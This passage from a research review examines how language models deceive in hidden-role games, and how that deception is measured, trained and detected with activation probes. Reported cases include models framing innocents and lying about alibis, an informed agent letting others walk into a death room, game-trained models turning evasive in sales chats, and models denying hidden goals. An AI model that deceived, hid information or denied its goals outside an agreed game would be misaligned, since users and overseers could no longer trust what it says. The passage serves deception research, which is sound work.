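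A useful version of this study would first use the game's record of who was where to label messages as honest or deceptive, then classify the deceptive ones by form. It should also include stronger models, since Llama 3.2 was already old and weak by 2026.

### Traitors who steer the vote

The Among Us study has no separate category for casting suspicion, but the effects can appear in votes. *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) uses a game much like Werewolf, with three traitors against seven faithful players and no special roles. Curvo instructed the traitors to deceive. Every player in a game used the same model, and each model played ten games.

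| Model | Traitors who survived | Faithful players' votes that named a traitor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 56% |

Ten games is a small sample, but the gap in survival is unlikely to be due to chance. While all three traitors were still playing, a random vote by a faithful player would have named a traitor more than a third of the time. GPT-4o's faithful players did far worse than that, so something in the discussion must have led them toward innocent people. The traitors always voted together, and the faithful players may have mistaken their agreement for evidence.

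Curvo concludes that GPT-4o is better at deceiving but also easier to deceive, and that skill at deception may grow faster than skill at detecting it. The experiment can't separate GPT-4o's skill at deceiving from its susceptibility to deception, because it was always deceiving copies of itself. Three models are also too few to show a trend. Every model scored 100% on Curvo's direct measure of how effectively traitors got faithful players eliminated, so that measure couldn't distinguish between them.

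### How werewolves talk

If lying left clear traces in an agent's wording, other players could detect it without checking any facts. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such traces in 5,404 public speeches by 12 models in 150 twelve-player games of Chinese Werewolf. The main comparison used only ordinary werewolves and ordinary villagers, because players with special roles have their own things to talk about, such as a seer's nightly checks.

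After adjusting for the model and speech length, the researchers found that werewolves used more words expressing certainty than villagers did, and also more expressing uncertainty. Both differences were small, at about 0.07 dictionary matches per 100 words. Werewolves also used fewer aggressive words. They seemed to use more emotional language, but this depended almost entirely on the Chinese word *tai*, meaning "too", as in "too much of a coincidence". Without that word, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002 matches per 100 words.

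Three people who knew the game also rated 392 speeches without seeing the speakers' roles. They gave werewolves higher scores for explaining themselves excessively, presenting themselves as trustworthy, talking about themselves and showing emotion. The largest difference was in excessive explanation, at 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The raters found no clear difference in unsupported confidence, even though the word count had shown more expressions of certainty.

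Five language models then tried to tell from a single speech whether the speaker was a werewolf or a villager, after seeing two examples of each. They were right between 61% and 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This modest advantage may not come from detecting lies. A simpler program could distinguish villagers from innocent players with special roles about 90% of the time, although both were on the same side. Software can evidently learn to recognize roles from what players talk about, without detecting whether they are lying.

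Cui, Yang and colleagues also had six models write speeches for the same 200 moments, first as villagers and then as werewolves told to speak like villagers. The werewolf speeches had 0.164 more matches for expressions of certainty per 100 words. The public discussion was identical, so it can't explain the difference. But the werewolf instructions changed both the speaker's identity and its goal, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered.

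No one checked whether any of these speeches was true. A werewolf may make an accurate point about somebody's vote, and a villager may sincerely accuse the wrong person. An attribute game like the one with the green scarf would make this check easy, because the program stores what every suspect wore and what every player noticed. Researchers could then compare a culprit's lies with the same culprit's true statements, instead of comparing everything werewolves say with everything villagers say.

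## What a win does and does not show about deception

A culprit can escape without fooling anybody, so a win by the culprit's side does not prove that it deceived well. That inference depends on four claims, each of which can be false even when that side wins.

| Claim | What else could explain the win |
|---|---|
| The culprit's side won more often than luck and the rules would predict | Rules that favor that side, or a lucky vote |
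| It won because the innocent players suspected the wrong person | Quick kills, or a time limit that ran out |
| They suspected the wrong person because of what the culprit said or left out | Weak detectives, or false statements by honest players |
| The culprit meant to mislead them | A mistake by the culprit that happened to help |

Suppose the guests in the stolen-ring case accuse Cope, and Finch goes free. Finch may have framed Cope, Dale may have misremembered who left the study, or the guests may have guessed. Finch gets the same score in all three situations. A loss is no better as evidence of how well Finch lied, because even a very good liar loses if two witnesses happened to see the scarf.

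### What guessing would achieve

Carrot-Parsnip is a hidden-role game that consists almost entirely of talk. Four of the five players are Carrots and one is secretly the Parsnip. After three rounds of discussion the players vote, and anyone with at least three votes is eliminated. The Carrots win only if they eliminate the Parsnip. There are no clues, so if the Parsnip behaved exactly like a Carrot, a group that always eliminated someone would be right 20% of the time.

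Copies of GPT-4o-mini played 250 games. The Carrots eliminated the Parsnip in 63 of them (25%), eliminated one of their own in 166, and eliminated nobody in 21. The Parsnip therefore won 75% of the games, but it would have won at least 80% if it had given nothing away. The shortfall is unlikely to be luck, since a group that only guessed would have only about a 2.6% chance of finding the Parsnip 63 or more times. The high win rate is therefore not a sign of skilled deception, and what GPT-4o-mini said as the Parsnip seems to have hurt it slightly. Many Parsnips cast suspicion on others without evidence, which itself looked suspicious.

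The 20% baseline assumes that the group always agrees on a target. If each player instead voted at random for one of the other four, somebody would get three votes in only about a quarter of games, and the Parsnip would be eliminated in 5%. The Carrots did five times better than that, but most of the difference would come from agreeing on a name rather than from spotting the Parsnip. Counting only the 229 games with an elimination avoids this problem, because chance is then 20% under either assumption. The Parsnip was eliminated in 63 of those games, or 28%.

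Even a group that beats chance may be reacting to something other than deception. When four copies of Grok 4.1 Fast played with one Claude Haiku 3, they could have voted Haiku out just for sounding different. To test this, the game's designer ran 50 games in which Haiku was the Parsnip and 50 in which everybody was a Carrot, and told the players only that both kinds were equally likely. The Groks eliminated Haiku in 23 of the 50 games when it was the Parsnip and in five of the 50 when it was a Carrot, so sounding different evidently mattered a little, though much less than being the Parsnip. Other hidden-role games could use the same control, but it doubles the number of games.

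### The same culprit, different opponents and rules

Claude Sonnet 4.5 won all ten of its games as the Parsnip against Grok. Under slightly different rules, which made a game without an elimination a draw, it again won ten out of ten against Grok, but only five out of nine against copies of itself. The samples are small, but since the same model played the Parsnip each time, the most likely reason for the difference is that Sonnet 4.5 was also a better detective than Grok. A win rate therefore depends on the detectives as well as the culprit, and a high one against weak detectives is little evidence of skill at deception.

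The rules can matter even more. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) describes AmongUs-X, a text version of Among Us that 21 models played for a total of 8,718 games. When each model played against copies of itself with four crew members, impostors won 6.5% of games with one impostor and 54% with two. Two impostors can back up each other's stories, but they also need fewer kills to equal the crew in number. Anyone who compares impostors' win rates from two studies without checking these settings could mistake a difference in rules for a difference in skill.

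### When honest players lose the game themselves

Werewolves can also benefit from mistakes they did nothing to cause. In a July 2026 audit, Gao and colleagues ran nine-player games in which every player used the same model, deepseek-chat. The werewolves won 79.5% of 200 games. The researchers then ran another 200 games with the same random seeds, but added a program's estimates of every player's role to the agents' prompts. The werewolves' win rate fell to 61%. The good side won 58 games it had previously lost and lost 21 it had previously won.

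The program starts from each agent's current estimate b that another player has a certain role, and updates it after events such as votes, deaths and public claims:

logit(new b) = logit(old b) + w × d × c

Here logit(b) is ln(b/(1 − b)), w is the weight of that kind of event, d is the direction it points for the role, and c is the credibility the agent assigns to the source. For example, if an accusation from a trusted player adds 0.5, a suspicion of 30% rises to 41%. If the agent assigns the accuser half that credibility, the suspicion rises only to 35%. Gao and colleagues set the weights by hand, so the resulting suspicions are the program's estimates and may differ from the model's own.

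Some of the improvement may have come from the witch, who can poison one player per game. Without the estimates, the witch used the poison in 29 of the 200 games and killed an innocent player in 22 of them. With the estimates, the witch used it in 11 games and killed an innocent player in four. Each of these errors gives the werewolves an extra kill and can happen without anyone lying.

Gao and colleagues could not establish why the estimates helped. When only the good side received them, it won 25% of games, and when only the werewolves received them, the good side won 31%. It is odd that giving the werewolves the estimates helped their opponents at all, although with 150 games each, the gap between the two figures could be chance. The agents chose the program's top suspect only about 21% of the time. Perhaps the extra text made them more cautious in general. A stronger instruction to follow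 the estimates did not help, possibly because the top suspect was often barely ahead of the next.

The werewolves' win rate changed by 18.5 points although the model playing them stayed the same, so the win rate was a poor measure of how well they deceived anyone, if they did so at all.

### Asking players what they believe

If deception means changing what others believe, a direct way to measure it is to ask them what they believe. AmongUs-X prompts every living player to estimate how likely each of the others is to be an impostor, before a meeting's discussion and again just before the vote. With open-weight models, it also prompts the model with the question of whether a given player is the impostor and compares the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word. This second method helps because an impostor may misreport its beliefs to keep its cover.

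Mirakhor calls the main measure of deception "deceptive efficacy". For impostor i it is the average, over the crew members j, of

(j's suspicion of i before the discussion) − (j's suspicion of i after it)

A positive score means suspicion fell. Mirakhor measures detection by subtracting the average squared error of a crew member's beliefs from 1, so a perfect detective scores 1.

Twenty of the models then played one another in 6,798 games. Mirakhor rated each model separately in each role as log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of games the model won in that role, and checked which measures were associated with a high rating.

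| Rating | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| As crew | Accuracy of beliefs about who is an impostor | 0.81 |
| As crew | Agreement on whom to vote for | 0.83 |
| As impostor | Fall in suspicion during discussion | 0.22 |
| As impostor | Kills and survival combined | 0.47 |

The crew ratings track detection, but the impostor ratings are a very poor measure of deception. The correlation of 0.22 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.42. Two other, more sophisticated rating systems gave lower correlations, 0.19 and 0.17. The link with kills and survival is to be expected, because an impostor wins by killing crew members while staying alive. The weak correlation with deception fits Milkowski and Weninger's finding that deception rarely improved win rates in their version of Among Us.

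Mirakhor goes further and concludes that impostors won without deceiving anybody. In games against copies of themselves, all 21 models had negative scores for deceptive efficacy, between −0.167 and −0.005, so the crew usually suspected the impostor more after a discussion than before it.

An impostor can deceive a crew member and still get a negative score. Suppose a crew member suspects each of four other players equally, at 25%. Honest testimony clears one of them, which by itself would raise suspicion of each remaining player to 33%. If the impostor's lie holds suspicion of it to 28%, the lie has worked, but the impostor's score is still −0.03. When listeners respond sensibly to evidence, their belief in the truth rises on average, and a good liar may at most slow the rise. The score should therefore be compared with the score from the same meeting when the impostor says nothing. A program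 that can save and reload a game could run both versions.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. Models with more accurate beliefs as crew tended to score worse as impostors (a correlation of −0.75 in games against copies of themselves). They may have been worse at lying, or the copies they played against may have been better at identifying impostors.

The program in AmongUs-X also prepares much of the impostor's deception. After a kill, it chooses a false alibi and offers three ready-made lies, and it rejects statements in which the impostor gives itself away. This check raised the share of impostors' messages containing a false alibi from 18% to 55%. The program also helps the listeners by comparing claims about locations with its records, and it can mark them as confirmed or as lies. These aids keep clumsy confessions from deciding the game, but the scores then measure how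 well a model uses prepared lies against listeners who have help in catching them.

The evidence on detection has weak points too. Mirakhor describes detection as solved, but in games with four crew members and two impostors the average detection score was 0.75. At the start of such a game, a crew member who knew nothing and gave every other player a 40% chance of being an impostor would score 0.76. Mirakhor also reports that the players' stated beliefs were well calibrated, meaning that players given a 70% chance of guilt were guilty about 70% of the time. The beliefs may well be accurate, but the supporting table can't confirm it, because impostors make up only 2% to 6% of the players being judged there, when the rules imply at least 20%.

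### Checking what players say

*QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured whether players' statements were true, rather than what effect they had. In the game, five Geese do tasks around a map of ten rooms while one Duck tries to kill them. GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 played 270 games, 30 for each combination of Geese model and Duck model.

The program records where every player was at every moment and whom they could see. After the game, a language model breaks each statement in the discussion into separate claims, such as "I was in the library" or "I saw Bob leave". Ordinary code then checks each claim against the record. A person who reviewed 200 claims agreed with the result for 199.

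The Geese were the honest players, but 15.1% of their checkable claims about where they had been or whom they had seen were false. When they accused somebody, they had relevant first-hand observations 45% of the time, were following another player's accusation 43% of the time, and had neither kind of support in the remaining 11.5% of cases. GPT-5.5 had the best record as the Geese, winning 81% of games, yet 16% of its claims about places and sightings were false.

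Ducks made false claims 22.1% of the time, and Yuan and colleagues call this figure the deception rate. But Ducks presumably misremember things too. If they did so as often as the Geese, about two thirds of their false claims would be mistakes rather than lies. This estimate is rough because the Ducks' figure covers more kinds of claim than the Geese's.

The rate of false claims also explains little about who won. Claude Opus 4.7 won 13% of its games as the Duck and Gemini-3.1-Pro won 32%, although their rates of false claims were similar, at 20% and 25%. Gemini-3.1-Pro, however, used more of its opportunities to kill.

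Yuan and colleagues describe the lies as crude because only 1.3% of the Ducks' false claims were near misses and the rest flatly contradicted the record. But the players can't see the record. A Duck who has just killed somebody in the kitchen might claim to have been in an empty library. The program would count this as a crude lie, but no Goose could contradict it. The label "near miss" also applies only to claims about duration, such as having been in a room "the whole time", so the measure misses most ways of being subtle. It also can't count misleading omissions.

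The Geese ejected the Duck after 75% of the meetings in which it had told a checkable lie. We can't tell whether lying got it caught without the same figure for meetings in which it told no such lie. The Geese won 76% of all games, so they may have caught the Duck about as often whether or not it had told such a lie. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the audit doesn't measure how convincing a lie is, and suggest letting people play alongside the models to find out.

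### Are models harder to catch than people?

If a single outside detective reads every transcript, no culprit can benefit from facing weaker opponents, which removes one of the rival explanations. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) used this design to compare 35 games of Mafia between copies of GPT-4o with 28 games between people whom other researchers had recruited online. GPT-4-Turbo read each transcript up to the end of a given day, with the roles of eliminated players removed, and named two players as the mafia.

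Two names picked at random from ten players will include at least one mafia member 38% of the time (1 − 8/10 × 7/9). The human games had slightly fewer players on average, which raises the probability to 40%.

| Transcript up to | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% | 46% |
| Day 2 | 51% | 57% |
| Day 3 | 69% | 74% |
| Day 4 | 78% | 63% |
| All days | 52% | 59% |

The figures show how often GPT-4-Turbo correctly named at least one mafia member. It named both in 8% of the GPT-4o transcripts and 13% of the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people do.

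The evidence for this is weak. The overall gap of six points is smaller than its standard error of about seven, which is probably too low because it counts transcripts from different days of the same game as separate games. The result also reverses on day 4, contrary to Kao and colleagues' claim that it holds whatever the day, although fewer than ten games of each kind lasted that long.

The two sets of transcripts also differ greatly in length. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words and people's averaged six. Multiplying by the number of messages gives nearly 30,000 words per game for GPT-4o and about 430 for people. GPT-4-Turbo may have had trouble finding the useful parts of the longer transcripts. Kao and colleagues reject this explanation because accuracy rose as the transcripts got longer. But later days also add votes and deaths, which can reveal a great deal, so accuracy could rise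 even if the length was a handicap.

They also count everything a mafia member says as a lie, so one who only makes small talk is rated as good a deceiver as one who invents an alibi, if neither stands out. A fairer test would give people and models the same limit on message length and have several detectives, including humans, read the results. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo are also far behind the models of late 2026.

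### What an Elo rating combines

*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026), published in November, reports a tournament between the newest models. They played Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Werewolf in which every player has a role with its own power. The evil players know one another, and one of them, the Demon, kills somebody each night. The good players win if they execute the Demon. Patel ran 386 games, in each of which one model played all the good players and another played all the evil ones.

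GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first, about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Elo is a rating system from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will beat the other. With a lead of d points, a player's expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which is 92% for 430 points.

That is a very large improvement for seven months, but winning takes several skills. A good team has to share information, combine it and see through lies. An evil team has to lie, coordinate, choose whom to kill and use its powers at the right moment. Both have to follow complicated rules and remember a long game. Patel therefore attributes the gains to coherence over long periods, coordination and strategic reasoning, not to deception alone.

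If GPT-6 Astra plays each side equally often against Claude Opus 4.6 and wins 92% of games overall, it must win at least 84% of its games as the evil team, even if it wins every game as the good team. We can infer much less from a smaller lead. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of games, which could be 64% on each side, or 90% as good and 38% as evil.

Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard for the same game, publishes both figures. In its May 2026 version, the two leading models were only four points apart.

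| Model | Rating | Wins as good | Wins as evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1747 ± 105 | 76% | 74% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1743 ± 101 | 88% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1636 ± 77 | 68% | 42% |
| All models | – | 60% | 40% |

Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro have nearly the same rating but appear to have different strengths, although some of the difference may be chance because they played only 34 and 26 matches. Claude Opus 4.6 won 68% of its games as good and 42% as evil, but 42% is slightly above the average for the evil side, shown in the bottom row.

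In each match the two models play the same set-up twice and swap teams in between, as Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* explains, so neither benefits from getting the easier side. This makes the overall rating fair, but the rating still mixes the two roles. A better model would give each player two ratings:

logit(chance that evil wins) = a + e − g

Here e is the evil team's rating as evil, g is the good team's rating as good, and a is the advantage the rules give evil (negative on Clocktower Radio, where good wins more often). Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* does this in Werewolf, with one Elo rating as a wolf and another as a villager. The drawback is having twice as many ratings to estimate from the same games.

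In 26 of the 37 pairs of models that played each other in both roles in AmongUs-X, the crew won more often whichever model played it. Mirakhor argues that a single rating per model can't capture this pattern. Adding a fixed bonus for the crew to those ratings can capture it, just as chess statisticians allow for the advantage of playing White.

Other designs avoid relative ratings. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, a thesis on the game Secret Hitler, includes players that follow fixed rules among the opponents it uses for comparison. *hidden role games as a trusted model eval* instead uses GPT-5-mini as a baseline, swaps in other models one at a time and hides their identities. If the detectives stay the same, a higher win rate for a new culprit can't come from weaker opponents. It can still come from better kills, so the win rate measures success as a culprit,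 of which lying is only one part.

### Private reasoning and private messages

Patel's transcripts show more about deception than the ratings do. In one game, GPT-6 Astra played evil against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that gets information about who is evil. A teammate whose power would still work after death privately suggested that the Demon accuse it. The Demon did, and the good team executed the teammate. A good player then used a power to learn the dead player's role, and announced that the accusation had been right and the Investigator was genuine. The Demon became the most trusted player, and evil won.

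Here the record supports the inference that the Demon won by deception. The private message shows a plan, the Demon falsely claimed in public to be the Investigator, and a good player said aloud that the claim had been convincing. That trust then kept the Demon alive. Yet the accusation was true, so a check of the kind used in *QUACK* would have found nothing wrong with it.

In another game, the evidence of deception came from a model's private reasoning, which it writes before acting and other players can't see. Claude Opus 5.5 played an evil character who would become the new Demon if the current one died, and it noted privately that the good players would have no way of knowing this. In public, it joined the calls to execute the Demon and added that if the game continued, they should execute a certain good player next. That player was the Saint, whose execution would make the evil team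 win. The public speech alone could have come from an honest player who reasoned badly.

Comparing private reasoning with public speech is therefore a good way to tell lies from mistakes. Suppose the record shows a Duck in the kitchen, but the Duck says it was in the library. The Duck lied if its reasoning mentions the kitchen, but it probably misremembered if its reasoning also places it in the library. Researchers could use this comparison to find out how many of the Ducks' false claims in *QUACK* were lies.

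A plan to deceive in a model's private reasoning is evidence of intent, but a model may also settle on an alibi without writing the decision down, or leave it out because it expects somebody to read the reasoning. A count of lies based on private reasoning is therefore a minimum, and a model that writes less reasoning will seem more honest than one that writes more.

The set-up can also influence what a model writes in its reasoning. Clocktower Radio requires models to write out several possible explanations of the game before they act, and AmongUs-X places a false alibi in the impostor's prompt. A model that repeats this alibi in its private notes shows that it read its prompt, which is weaker evidence of intent to deceive than a lie it made up on its own.

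Culprits need private messages to each other more than they need written reasoning. In the game with the false Investigator, the teammate had to tell the Demon about the plan, no matter how little of its own reasoning it wrote down. Copies of one model might sometimes coordinate without messages, but they usually have to explain a plan that depends on one player's secret power. A designer who doesn't want to rely on visible reasoning can therefore give the culprit an accomplice and record their messages.

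## Whether behaviour in the game carries over to other settings

GPT-6 Astra won a game of Blood on the Clocktower by pretending to be the Investigator, and the game's record proved that it had deceived its opponents. Patel's set-up had put it on the evil team, which can hardly win by telling the truth. The win is therefore evidence of what a model can do when the rules call for deception (its ability), but poor evidence of how often it deceives when it has a reasonable honest alternative (its propensity).

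In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) distinguish tests of ability from tests of propensity, and present their text version of the game as a test of ability. A test of propensity has to leave the choice to the model.

### Is a bluff in a game dishonest?

Few people would call a poker player dishonest for bluffing, because everyone has agreed to play a game that includes it. The same is true of a werewolf who claims to be a villager. On this view, a model that lies in Werewolf is only following the rules, and we can't infer from its lies whether it would lie to a customer.

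In *LieCraft*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) worry that a model that recognizes it is playing a game will behave in ways it would not elsewhere. They connect this worry to the "magic circle", a term from the study of play for a space in which ordinary social rules are suspended.

The usual reply is that an agent that can keep a false story consistent and work out what its listeners are able to check could use the same skill to hide a failed task from its employer. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso add that the game is a good stand-in for situations in which deception would help an agent reach its goal.

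I think the objection is right about honesty, because an agreed bluff betrays nobody's trust. A count of bluffs therefore shouldn't lower our opinion of a model's character. The reply is right that agreement doesn't make skill at deception harmless, but it depends on that skill carrying over to other settings. The forum post announcing the study, also called *Among Us*, says only that deception ability "probably generalizes from games to elsewhere".

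A designer can weaken the objection that games permit lying by making it against the rules. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) makes a model the secret leader of the fascists in a late round of a game based on Secret Hitler. The other players demand to know which side it is on. A law in the game forbids lying, but nothing enforces it and the incoming president can pardon a liar. The law is still part of a game, however, so breaking it may not show that the model would break rules elsewhere.

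### When models choose their side

LieCraft measures propensity by letting the players choose their roles. Five players go through three missions. At the start of each mission, every player secretly decides to be a cooperator, who helps the mission, or a defector, who sabotages it. The players then take turns choosing a card from a shared hand, and the game shuffles the five chosen cards before revealing them, so everyone can see that somebody played a harmful card but not who it was. Defectors can plausibly blame bad luck, since even five cooperators who play perfectly produce three harmful cards in about 9% of missions. After discussing the cards, the players vote on whether to continue, and at the end of the mission the cooperators can accuse somebody.

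Olson and colleagues wrote ten themes for the same rules. The default is a fantasy quest. In the insurance theme, defectors try to deny as many claims as possible for profit, and in the hospital theme they secretly favor certain patients. Twelve models played more than 1,000 games. The table shows how often some of the models chose to be defectors.

| Model | Fantasy | Finance | Insurance | Criminal | All ten themes |
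|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24% | 1% | 0% | 26% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 10% | 1% | 43% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 | 88% | 17% | 5% | 29% | 22% |
| Gemma3-27B | 15% | 85% | 0% | 88% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 87% | 77% | 84% | 80% |
| Average of 12 models | 40% | 46% | 14% | 42% | 28% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 fit the magic circle idea fairly well, because both defected much more often in the fantasy quest than in most of the realistic themes. But Gemma3-27B seldom defected in the fantasy quest and nearly always did in the finance theme, where defectors exploit a market crisis for profit. The theme strongly affects how models behave, but they do not consistently deceive more when the setting looks like a game.

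Olson and colleagues mark the criminal theme as reversed, since the cooperators are carrying out a crime and the alternative is to go along with undercover police. Deceiving the group may be the more ethical choice there, so Claude's 26% is not obviously worse than its 0% in the insurance theme.

The scoring also favors defectors. Olson and colleagues set the points so that, by their calculation, a defector's expected score is higher than a cooperator's, to compensate for the risk. Defecting would therefore make sense for a model trying only to maximize points, which may partly explain Gemini's 80%. Yet Claude ranked first overall while almost always cooperating, so in practice honesty did not lower its score much.

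Models' willingness to be defectors in these games did not match their skill at it. Claude was the least willing but the most successful, winning nearly half the time when it was a defector. Gemini was the most willing and deceived less effectively, although it was the best at identifying other defectors. Claude would therefore look like the most worrying of the twelve models if they were ranked by success, but the least worrying if they were ranked by choice.

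However, Claude's success rate comes from an unusual sample. If each model played an equal share of the games, Claude was a defector in only about 60 missions, and about nine in ten of those had the fantasy or criminal theme. Its success rate is therefore almost no evidence of how well it would deceive in a hospital.

Olson and colleagues also tested versions of the open models altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models chose to defect much more often, while Qwen and Llama changed less. The altered models were worse at achieving their goals, even when they were more willing to deceive.

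Models that were better at accusing defectors also tended to be better at sabotage. This pattern comes from twelve models from 2025 or earlier, and both scores may simply reflect general competence.

### One sentence can change the rate

More recent models also deceive when nobody assigns them a deceptive role. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) put four agents in a Minecraft world with three food rooms and a "death room". An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points, two agents in the same food room score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses a point. One agent secretly knows which room is the death room. It can warn the others and still try to get a food room to itself, or it can let another agent walk into the death room.

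The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of 392 runs. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Deception is defined broadly here and includes staying silent while another agent heads for the death room. The two Claude models usually went further and proposed the death room to someone else. Only one run fell into the category for false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge.

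Casey and colleagues then told all four agents that one of them knew which room was deadly, without saying which agent it was. Deception fell for most models, including from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5, but stayed high for Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. Some models began to lie instead of staying silent. The number of runs with an outright false statement rose from one to 42, and in nearly all of these the informed agent denied knowing anything when another agent asked.

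Telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal made much less difference. Only Claude Opus 5 changed substantially, from 100% to 76%. The models may have given no weight to the other agents' welfare, or may have treated a death in Minecraft as part of the game. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that a model may take the consequences of deception less seriously in a game than in real use. The instructions also told each agent to maximize its score and told the informed agent that its knowledge was secret, which a model could reasonably interpret as permission to keep quiet.

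A propensity is therefore a rate for a model in a particular situation, so a single figure can't describe how honest the model is in general. The wording of the situation matters too, as Barbi and colleagues suspected when they replaced "accuse" with "award" in WhoDunitEnv. But neither LieCraft nor Four Bridges isolates the effect of vocabulary. Each LieCraft theme changes the role names, the story and the moral stakes together, and the extra sentence in Four Bridges gives the agents new information.

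A reader of the *Among Us* post proposed a cleaner test that would replace "impostor" and "crewmate" with neutral names such as "role a" and "role b", and "kill" with "tag out". The rules would stay the same, but the game would no longer use words that a model could associate with strategy guides in which impostors lie. The researchers agreed that this was worth doing.

### Training a model on games

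Training a model on some games and testing it on others can show whether behaviour carries over. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (November 2026), He, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolf, Undercover and Insider. The model first imitated the moves of stronger models that had won. It then played many games itself, and reinforcement learning made the choices that led to wins more likely. The researchers tested it against Gemma-3-27B on those three games and on Spyfall, Resistance and the Chameleon, which were not used in training.

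The model's win rate on the games it was trained on rose from 33% to 57% after imitation and 81% after reinforcement learning. On the three other games, imitation made almost no difference (39% before and 40% after), but reinforcement learning raised the win rate to 54%.

The second gain, to 54% on the untrained games, is less secure than the first. A repeat of the same training had fallen back to 38% by the same stage, no better than the original model. Ten runs with a lighter version of the training averaged 46%. The 54% was also the main run's best result on those games, and further training lowered it to 45%. The games are also similar to one another. In Spyfall and the Chameleon, one player lacks a secret that the others share, much as in Undercover.

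The gains also depended on which side the model played. The table combines all six games and includes Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent the model had never played against in training.

| Side | Opponent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, looking for the hidden players | Gemma-3-27B | 26% | 44% | 61% |
| Majority | Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 41% | 57% |
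| Hidden | Gemma-3-27B | 46% | 52% | 74% |
| Hidden | Qwen3.8-27B | 27% | 38% | 38% |

Reinforcement learning improved the majority side's play against both opponents, but the hidden side's only against Gemma. The model seems to have learned to deceive Gemma in particular, whereas sharing information and coordinating votes help against any opponent. Zhang and colleagues also found that skill at finding the hidden players held up against new opponents in Werewolf-style games. Their trained model won 72% to 96% of its games on the good side, depending on the opponent.

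AI-LieDar tests whether language models are truthful outside games. In its 290 simulated conversations, an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a known fault in the zipper of a product it is selling. Other language models judged whether the assistant told the truth, told a partial lie by concealing or equivocating, or said something false.

| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | False statement |
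|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| After imitation | 26% | 27% | 47% |
| After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 21% | 39% | 40% |
| After 240 steps | 24% | 45% | 31% |

During reinforcement learning, false statements became less common, but partial lies replaced them, and the share of truthful conversations did not change significantly. In the games, hidden players similarly made fewer statements they knew to be false but more often cast suspicion on players they knew to be innocent. Counting only false statements would suggest that the games had made the model more honest, when it had mostly become more evasive.

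This is the most direct evidence of carry-over, though it concerns one small model in simulated conversations. He and colleagues also did not train a comparison model for the same amount on something other than social games, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from learning to hide a role and how much from fine-tuning in general. This is especially true of the first stage, in which the model imitated GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o and may have picked up their habits along with their tactics.

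Their wider test on 17 social games suggests that the carry-over is limited. The trained models improved at hidden-role games and, for two of the three model sizes, at bargaining. They did not improve significantly at bluffing games or in the remaining categories. Reasoning may carry over more readily. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025) used self-play in two-player games to strengthen reasoning, but those games have no hidden teams.

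### Detecting deception from a model's activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, might also be similar when it deceives in a game and when it deceives elsewhere. To test this, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations to detect deception. They usually report the probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random deceptive example higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

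Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on the model Phi-4 using text unrelated to Among Us, including factual questions with an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest. They then applied the probes to the game. The best scores were 0.99 for deception and 0.94 for lying. They report that probes trained on the game also work in other settings.

These scores are less impressive than they look. The labels for deception and for being an impostor were almost the same, so a detector could score well by recognizing the role alone, as with the Werewolf speeches. One probe scored 0.98 on the players' speeches when Phi-4's input was the speech alone, without the rest of the game. A speech alone doesn't show whether a claim about somebody's location is true, so the probe must have relied largely on how impostors talk.

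The probes also failed on a set of true and false answers to factual questions that came without any instruction to be dishonest. Among Us and the "pretend you're dishonest" data may be alike in that the model plays a dishonest character in both.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) deals with this problem by defining its target as a knowing falsehood, a statement that the model believes is false. Some of its training data was generated with Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's Among Us program, but an impostor's true statement does not count as a falsehood under this definition, so a probe that relied only on the player's role would mislabel it.

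Their probes carried over well to tasks that are not games. In one test, agents did ordinary computer work while also following hidden instructions to do something else. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agents' actions. In another test, eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal denied having it. The probes had to distinguish these false denials from true denials of other goals, and scored above 0.9 for five models but only 0.63 for the worst.

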